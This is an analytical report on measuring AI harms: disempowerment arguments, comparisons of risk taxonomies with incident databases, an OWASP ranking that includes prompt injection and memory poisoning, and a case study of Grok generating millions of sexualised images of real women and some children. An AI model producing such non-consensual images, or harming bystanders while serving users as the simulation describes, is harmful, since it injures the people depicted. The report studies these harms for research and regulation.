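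Surveillance can give a government power by changing what people dare to do, so counting cameras isn't enough to measure that power. Suppose a city puts face recognition cameras in ten of 20 similar squares, chosen at random, and attendance at protests falls by 20% in those squares and by 5% in the others. The difference of 15 percentage points is evidence that the cameras deterred people. But if some protesters moved to the squares without cameras, the comparison would exaggerate the loss, so researchers would also need to count protesters across the whole city.

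Researchers can also calculate a loss of power directly, at least in a simulation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) places an AI assistant, its user and a bystander in small grid worlds, and measures how much control the bystander has over what happens next. When assistants could intervene directly, one that tried to work out the user's goal reduced the bystander's power in 96% of the generated worlds, compared with 27% for one that tried to maximise the user's own power. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander.

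The simulation is useful because it counts a loss to someone who never chose to use the AI. The percentages describe the worlds the researchers generated, so they don't measure how often this happens in a real town or company.

### Structural risk

Arguments about larger shifts in power are more developed than measurements of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that sorting harms into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step in a long chain of causes. They call for a structural perspective, which means studying how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

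One of their examples is the railway system before the First World War. According to some historians, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made war harder to avoid. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Similarly, AI that made it easier to find hidden nuclear missiles could tempt a frightened government to strike first, even if no AI system took part in the attack.

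Their other main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that frequent stops would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering closing the project. The crash at first looked like a failure of the car's vision, and an incident record that listed that as the cause would have pointed regulators towards better cameras, which wouldn't have solved the problem.

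The structural account implies that replacing the engineers would have left the risk about the same. It would gain support if companies under more competitive pressure switched off more safety features regardless of who their engineers were, and if the practice became less common when a regulator set the same rule for all of them. It would lose support if a few reckless managers made such decisions at each company they worked for. The main difficulty is that almost every accident has some incentive behind it, so researchers would have to say in advance which pressures should matter and by how much.

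### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over society without any AI system seizing power. In this account, economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, competition pushes institutions to adopt it, and they have less reason to care what people want. Voting and consumer choice also become weaker. Losses in one area then spread to others, for example when companies use wealth from AI to influence politics and culture. The process could eventually become impossible to reverse.

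Conversations with chatbots could be a starting point for testing part of this argument. Sharma and colleagues describe a future in which teams of people and AI systems make decisions that conflict with human values, but drive out purely human teams because the mixed teams are more efficient. Researchers could give the same decisions to both kinds of team and check whether the results differ in a consistent direction. They would also have to show that the mixed teams win business despite the difference. The rare harmful conversations in Claude's logs don't establish either point.

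Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and ignores that people notice when they are losing influence and respond by organising, protesting and electing new governments. Jedlička argues that the history of other technologies makes it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and expects conflict over AI to change its course or even reverse it.

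This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but a less convincing reason to expect resistance to succeed. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in this scenario employers no longer need them. The objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while people still have the bargaining power that the theory predicts they will lose. Jedlička uses the historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, so they don't show how often opposition to a technology has worked.

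A fall in workers' share of national income would fit the theory but wouldn't confirm it, since voters could still tax the owners of AI and share out the money. The evidence would be stronger if government policy followed public opinion less closely as states depended less on workers' taxes, and if attempts to restore people's influence kept failing. If AI replaced a large share of human work and elections still changed policy as much as before, that would count heavily against the theory. Stable democracy today is weak evidence either way, because the theory predicts the worst losses of influence only after AI has replaced much more human labour.

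### Finding a cause over several years

If trust in news fell from 37% to 30% by 2031, it would be hard to tell whether deepfakes were responsible. Their effect could take years to build up, and wars, elections and newspaper closures during those years could also change trust. Every country has AI-generated media, so researchers can't compare against one without it. Changes in the distribution of power are even harder to attribute, because a law passed this year could alter who controls an industry in ten years, and a company that gains power may influence the next law.

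Researchers can still use differences in timing and exposure to test whether deepfakes caused the fall in trust. If they did, trust should have dropped more where more deepfakes circulated, and only after they began to circulate. The test would require counts of deepfakes in each country that don't depend on press coverage. If phone makers introduced digital signatures in some countries a year before others, researchers could also compare how much people in the two groups of countries believed genuine recordings. This comparison would understate the effect, because both groups would see some of the same videos.

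The best data would come from following the same people for several years, starting before a change, and recording what they saw as well as what they believed. To study power, researchers would need regular records of who owns computing capacity, which suppliers public bodies use, how long it takes to switch suppliers, and which decisions officials have handed to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-term studies might detect a loss of human control in the armed forces before its worst effects, but says that the concept first needs a clearer formal definition. An army could begin by recording how often officers overrule an AI system's recommendations and how often the officers turn out to be right. If officers overrule the system less often over time, it could have improved or they could have stopped checking it. Inserting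 some deliberately wrong recommendations during exercises would help tell the two apart.

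## Comparing expert and developer risk lists with recorded incidents

Comparing a risk list with an incident database requires sorting both into the same categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) does this for three collections: the warnings that developers publish with their models, the risks that researchers listed in the MIT Repository, and the events in the AI Incident Database. Fraud and other misuse made up a larger share of the incidents than of either list, while economic and social damage made up a far larger share of the researchers' list than of the incidents. Rao and colleagues drew very different conclusions from these two mismatches of the same kind, interpreting the first as a blind spot and the second as foresight.

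### The three-way comparison

Developers describe a model's uses and limits in a document called a model card. In July 2024 Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the standard template blank. Many of the others contained text copied from another card, which left 2,672 cards with unique text about risks.

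The language model GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards, including repeats. It then sorted these mentions into the Repository's seven domains, along with the 869 incidents in the database in January 2025. People had already labelled the 967 risks then in the Repository. When GPT-4o labelled these risks as a test, it matched the human labels 83% of the time.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
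|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% with system failures | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | About 40% with discrimination | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

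Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and system failures, which account for about half of the incidents. In one of these, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Rao and colleagues consider the developers' concerns valid but conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation.

"Overlook" seems too strong a word for the researchers, who devoted 17% of their list to malicious use. It fits developers better, though that depends on the year. Misinformation would have made up around 30% of developers' warnings in 2022, more than twice its share of incidents, but two years later its share of warnings had fallen to a third of that level.

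The developers' warnings are also hard to compare with the incidents in this database. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, while the incidents include car crashes and false face recognition matches. Developers write model cards mainly for people who want to use the model properly, who have little use for a warning about fraud. A warning that developers copied into 1,000 cards counts 1,000 times, whereas the database had merged 4,406 news reports into its 869 incidents.

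### How much depends on the coder

Part of the gap between 17% and 22% for malicious use may come from the labelling, because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. In the test, GPT-4o put 32 of the Repository's risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. If the test covered all 967 risks, that is 3.3 percentage points, before subtracting any that people had put under malicious use and GPT-4o had not. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements were not really errors, because the categories overlap. But overlap can create a gap even without errors if people and the model choose between the categories differently.

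Other language models have since coded the same database. The AI Incident Database publishes one set of labels for 988 incidents, with 219 under discrimination and toxicity. Rao and colleagues found 27% in that category, or about 235 of their 869 incidents. The number fell although the database had grown, so the two models must have classified some incidents differently.

The same problem affects socioeconomic and environmental harm, where 4% of 869 is about 35 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three in any year from 2015 to 2025, which adds up to at most 33. The shares in the table are accurate enough to show that this domain is small, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

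### What a share can measure

A domain's share of a risk list shows how much people wrote about it, which may have little to do with how likely they thought its risks were. Suppose a researcher is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud and thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help cause a pandemic. She might write one entry about fraud, because there is little to explain, and five about different routes to a pandemic. Fraud would then make up a sixth of her list, even though she thinks it is far more likely than a pandemic.

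The incident shares have a different problem, since they depend on what journalists report. Malicious use accounts for about 191 of the 869 incidents and socioeconomic harm for about 35. Suppose the database captures one in 50 harms of the first kind and one in 500 of the second. The true totals would then be

$$191\times50=9{,}550\qquad\text{and}\qquad35\times500=17{,}500,$$

and the researchers would have given socioeconomic harm too little attention instead of too much. These reporting rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones.

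### Blind spot or foresight?

Rao and colleagues argue that the two gaps should be treated differently because socioeconomic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so they tend not to be reported in the news. For example, payroll records from the United States show a 19% shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. If AI caused even part of that shortfall, it affected many people, but the database might have one entry for it or none.

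This is a good reason to distrust the 4%, but it doesn't support the researchers' 18%. The database would be just as empty if these harms had never happened. To conclude that the researchers foresaw these harms, we would need separate evidence from payrolls, prices or energy use that the harms are occurring, and a prediction that could have been wrong. A list entry headed "increased inequality" can't be proved wrong, unlike a forecast that AI will cut graduate hiring by 10% by 2028.

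Fraud is easier to record because it usually has a victim and a date, so the incidents show that it is a real and recurring harm. But the length of a list is poor evidence that experts had a blind spot, because that is a claim about what they believed.

The word "fraud" is also misleading because the Repository's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. The subdomain accounts for 15% of the incidents, but an expert could have predicted the number of scams correctly without foreseeing the spread of fake nudes.

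A better test would be to ask experts for numerical predictions in advance. A panel could predict what share of adults will lose money next year to a scam that uses a cloned voice, and researchers could then survey a random sample of adults. If the panel predicted 0.1% and the survey found 1%, that would be a blind spot. Some victims won't know whether the voice was cloned, so researchers would need to check recordings or bank investigations for some of them.

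The method developed by Mengesha and colleagues could make such results comparable across domains because it estimates harm and exposure for one narrowly defined event at a time. They interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found support in industry, government and research for tracking clearly defined incidents this way.

### A second test, with security experts

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a narrower set of risks. OWASP, a security organisation, ranks the main risks in software built on language models. About 29 practitioners scored the candidate risks for the 2026 list. Lambros and Wilson, who help run the OWASP project, compared these scores with 6,639 incident records, nearly all from public databases of software vulnerabilities.

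For the 17 risks they could measure, the two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The agreement may therefore be no better than chance. They suggest a reason for each of the five largest mismatches:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads) | 1 | 12 | Defences stop most attacks |
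| Poisoning of a model's long-term memory | 4 | 16 | The threat is new |
| Attacks through the tools a model can use | 7 | 16 | The threat is new |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | Categories overlap, and many cases involve no flaw in a language model |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 | The category is very broad |

All of these explanations are plausible, but Lambros and Wilson chose them after seeing the mismatches, and none requires the experts to have been wrong. Researchers could test each one. If defences explain the low rank of prompt injection, companies' logs should show many blocked attempts. If memory poisoning is simply new, incidents of it should become more common over the next few years.

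Lambros and Wilson also call the experts' ranking robust because four other language models did no better at coding the incidents. That result supports the incident ranking, but it is not evidence of whether the experts were right.

The choice of incident record matters as much as the choice of experts. Security vulnerabilities and attacks make up 6% of the researchers' risks in the MIT Repository but only 1% of the AI Incident Database. That comparison suggests that researchers worry about them too much, but a researcher who used only the vulnerability databases, where Lambros and Wilson found 6,297 security records, would probably conclude that security deserved far more attention. Not all of these records count as harms, because some have nothing to do with language models and a vulnerability record can describe a flaw that nobody exploited.

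### The mix of incidents since January 2025

Malicious use has become much more prominent since Rao and colleagues collected their data. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's analysis of about 1,200 incidents, malicious use accounted for 35% of the total and 57% of the incidents from 2025. More than three-quarters of the malicious incidents were in the subdomain that includes fraud. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues merged from three databases, and system failures account for 13%.

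The gap between the researchers' 17% and the incident record appears to have widened, which makes a blind spot more plausible. But it may also have widened because deepfake tools spread, editors searched local news for more cases, and the merged collection relies heavily on an automated monitor.

A problem's share of recorded incidents can also fall while its number of incidents rises. System failures fell from 24% of the 869 incidents to 22% of the roughly 1,200 in the MIT analysis, but their number rose from about 209 to 268. The exact figures are uncertain because the two studies used different coders. But when malicious use grows faster than everything else, the combined share of the other domains has to fall, even if their numbers rise.

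New kinds of incident have also appeared. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database reported a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, alongside the familiar deepfake scams. Booth also reported a steady rise in delusions induced by chatbots. Developers writing model cards in 2024 had much less reason to think about agent incidents or chatbot-induced delusions, so a fair test of their foresight would compare their warnings with incidents involving the same models.

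### Categories for possible harms and actual ones

Some of the mismatch comes from using categories designed for possible harms to sort events that have happened. The Repository's socioeconomic domain includes competition between developers and weak governance, which make accidents more likely but rarely appear in the news as incidents. If a company rushed out a faulty product to beat a rival and it injured someone, a coder would probably classify the injury as a system failure. The socioeconomic domain would therefore look empty even if competition had caused half of the accidents in the database.

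The listed risks and recorded incidents also differ in timing. The Repository's coders classified 13% of its risks as arising before deployment, but only 22 of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or about 2%, are classified that way. Poor training data can cause harm only once people use the system, and a coder working from a news story may never learn about the flaw.

The domains also have no categories for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property, because they classify risks rather than harms, as Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A death caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice and a harmless wrong answer about football could both count as false information. Mylius added a separate scale that rates the severity of ten types of harm.

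Li and colleagues also had to change their categories. They began with existing taxonomies, and their initial list of failures contained only engineering problems, but in many incidents the software worked and people misused it. Their final taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure and 41 kinds of harm, including one, the overburdening of ecosystems, that they had not found in earlier work.

### Revising the categories, or using several sets

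A list that never changes becomes less useful as technology develops. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the current generation of language models would now put most incidents under "other". But revising the categories can create false trends. The Repository went from 23 subdomains to 24 when its makers added one for risks from several AI systems interacting. If coders move incidents with AI agents from "lack of capability or robustness" to the new subdomain, the older one will shrink even if systems haven't become more reliable.

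The severity scale has a similar problem because it has grown from 10 types of harm to 13. One of the tracker's charts shows each incident's highest rating across all types. The three added types can raise that rating but not lower it, so an incident coded with the new scale could look worse than an identical one coded with the old scale.

Mylius suggests using language models to recode old incidents whenever the categories change, and MIT plans to recode the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. This is much cheaper than paying people to do it, and it means incidents from every year are coded the same way. But recoding can't supply facts that the original reports left out, such as whether two AI agents were involved. Publishing the old and new codes side by side would also help readers see how much of a trend comes from the recoding.

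Using several sets of categories at once reduces the need for revisions. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, it also causes less trouble than having several definitions of an incident, because companies' legal duties depend on the definition. Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send €5,000. One set could record that a human caused the harm deliberately, another that the technology was voice generation, and a third that the loss was financial. A bank could count losses and a phone company could count cloned voices, and neither total would change if the MIT researchers split their fraud category in two.

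## One episode assessed by every method: sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social media platform X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Journalists, researchers and regulators all examined the episode at the time, so we can compare what each kind of evidence added.

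### The sequence of events

X gave users a tool for altering real photos on 29 December, according to The Independent. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted from Grok's account in the first days of January.

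On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, the company said nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. But Futurism reports that Grok's separate app and website continued to produce nude images of real people. Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising people without their consent in early February, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). Months later, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. The images disappeared after WIRED asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

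### The harm already had a name

Taxonomies covered this harm before X released the tool. The MIT Repository's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes humiliating and sexual images. British law has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, since March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires X to assess risks including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

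None of this seems to have changed the release. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under the EU law. None of them mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". They treated protecting children mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling what children could access. That approach does not protect a child who has never used X but whose photo someone else alters there.

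A checklist also needs people with the time and authority to act on it. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The episode is evidence that a taxonomy can fail, but not that taxonomies are useless, since we can't tell how many other companies held back a similar tool because of the same categories.

### Two entries or ten

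The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* covers the whole episode and links to 29 reports. A second entry, *Incident 1385*, covers images of one woman, Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis. The editors note that this entry is part of the larger incident.

The OECD monitor has at least ten entries on the episode. *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026) covers the first reports, while *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026) covers the response, including Indonesia's decision to block Grok. The monitor's four-day limit on gathering articles makes it likely that a single episode will be split into several entries. This episode therefore adds at least ten entries to the OECD monitor's total, compared with two in the other database.

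Software also placed the AI Incident Database's two entries in different risk domains. It classified the main incident as exposure to toxic content, under discrimination, and the images of Good as targeted manipulation, under malicious use. A researcher counting malicious use would include the images of Good but leave out the wider abuse they were part of. Both entries list the AI as the main cause, although users asked for every image.

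The reports behind the entries include the account of a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had posted a photo of herself on New Year's Eve, and a lawsuit by the mother of one of Musk's children. The reports also lead to evidence that a study of X would miss. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless images of girls on a dark web forum, whose users said they had made the images with Grok.

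### Estimating three million images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. It then scaled up the results, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out. They imply a total of about 4.62 million images:

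$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\times4.62\text{ million}\approx3.0\text{ million sexualised images}$$

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000}\times4.62\text{ million}\approx23{,}300\text{ sexualised images of children}$$

If the sample was random, chance has little effect on the larger figure, whose 95% confidence interval extends only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle's statement that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 such images is therefore too strong. Mistakes about age could cause more error than chance, since it is often hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a photo.

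The definition of "sexualised" matters most. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would seem to qualify. SpaceDaily points out that CCDH did not say how many images users had made without the consent of the people shown. Yet the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, describes all three million as non-consensual.

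Other researchers got very different shares. Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and counted only sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in minimal clothing in a set of more than 20,000 images. TechSpot quotes a researcher who put the sexualised share at 85%. At the low end, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) looked for non-consensual intimate images in about 50,000 conversations in which users had Grok make pictures.

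| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher quoted by TechSpot | Sexualised images | 85% of images |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | Non-consensual intimate images | About 3% of conversations |

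The two studies counted different things and used different samples, so the 3% doesn't refute the 65%. But the gap is a reason not to treat "three million" as the number of violations. Even 3% of 4.62 million images would be about 140,000, more than enough to justify urgent action.

None of these figures measures the number of victims, either. Conger and colleagues mention that the deepfake website Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person. Grok's users targeted ordinary members of X as well as celebrities, so its images may depict many more people. But a few women may also have appeared thousands of times.

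### Who the images showed

Women were the main targets. In AI Forensics' data, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Multiplying that by the 53% of images that showed people in minimal clothing gives about 43% of all images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found, although the definitions differ. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* (2026) reported that users were also singling out women in hijabs and saris.

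CCDH's figures imply that about one in 129 sexualised images showed a child. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and isn't limited to sexualised images.

These shares describe the victims, but they can't show whether Grok treated women and men differently. If 80% of requests concerned women and Grok complied equally often for everyone, about 80% of the images would show women. An audit could test for different treatment by making matched requests for women and men, using photos of adult volunteers. Auditors in Britain couldn't lawfully do this with photos of children, because possessing intimate images of under-18s is a crime even if the images are artificial (Ofcom, 2026). They could still check whether Grok recognises when an ordinary photo shows a child.

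### Effects on victims, users and advertisers

The rise in images is the clearest measured change in behaviour. Most of it probably wouldn't have happened without Grok, because existing tools had never produced public images on this scale. The figures can't separate the effect of the tool from that of Musk's promotion, because the tool had been available for only two of the nine days before his post.

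X may have benefited at first. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January, without mentioning the images. Other news could have drawn people to X that week, and total engagement could rise even if many women stopped posting.

The studies that counted images didn't measure whether the people in them posted fewer photos or left X, or whether advertisers spent less. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) reports that some institutions left X, but a few departures don't establish a trend.

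When Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, a difference-in-differences study could have estimated the effect on victims by comparing the number of photos women posted there with the number in neighbouring countries where Grok still worked. The comparison would probably understate the harm, because a user in another country could still alter an Indonesian woman's photo.

### What regulators could obtain

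Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. A week later it sent X legally binding requests for information. Ofcom also announced that it would test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Outsiders cannot legally compel X to provide information, and Marsh complains in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch on sexual images made without consent.

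The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, but generally not what a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate illegal images created by the standalone Grok service, even though it had fewer restrictions than Grok on X. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI.

Ofcom's evidence showed that account holders who hadn't proved their age could, in some circumstances, see pornography on X, a fault that had little to do with Grok. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It had still made no findings. If it decides that X broke the law, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

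The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission had no direct power over AI systems like Grok at the time, so it used its power over X as a platform. It is examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the outcome as still open.

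Indonesia and Malaysia acted within two weeks because they could block Grok without first establishing what X had known. A block stops some of the harm quickly, but it also stops legitimate uses and produces no evidence about the company's decisions. X introduced its own restrictions during the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much any one regulator, the press or the victims who complained influenced them.

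### The EU's ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, says providers must have adequate safeguards before they offer a system in the EU.

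Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. X did not mention Grok in its risk reports, which supports that criticism. But the new ban can reach an app that isn't part of a social network, because it applies to the AI system itself.

The ban may leave out many of the images CCDH counted. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini is sexualised under CCDH's definition, but it might not show her intimate parts. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, only 42% of the requests for non-consensual images involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. If companies obeyed the ban and users switched to swimwear, CCDH's measure might hardly fall. Draft guidelines could clarify which images the ban covers. The Commission is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella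 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### What a regulator could have learned, and when

| Method | Before release | In the first week | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies | This harm belongs in X's risk assessment | Nothing new | X's risk reports had left Grok out |
| Incident records | Similar tools had already hurt people, including schoolgirls in Spain | Grok had real victims, including children | How the abuse spread and continued after the restrictions |
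| Sampling of posts | Nothing about a tool not yet in use | More than half of sampled images showed people in minimal clothing | About three million sexualised images, with an unknown share made without consent |
| Audits and data on victims | Whether Grok refused such requests, if anyone had tested it | Most of those shown were women | Still no count of the people affected |
| Behavioural and market data | A baseline for how often women post photos | Image creation had surged | Any lasting change in posting or advertising, if someone had kept the baseline |
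| Regulators' powers | X's risk assessment, or its absence | X's first answers | Internal evidence, but no published findings on Grok |

AI Forensics published its analysis on 5 January, three days before X limited the tool to paying users. A regulator could therefore have known that the problem was serious without waiting for CCDH's larger estimate. Testing the tool with consenting adults before release could have given an even earlier warning, at very little cost.

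X could probably reduce the remaining uncertainty using its own records. They should show how often users asked Grok to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and how many different accounts those photos came from. Neither number would measure consent exactly, since a friend might have agreed to the edit as a joke, and an abuser might have posted a stolen photo from their own account. But together they would give a better estimate of the number of victims than another sample of the images.
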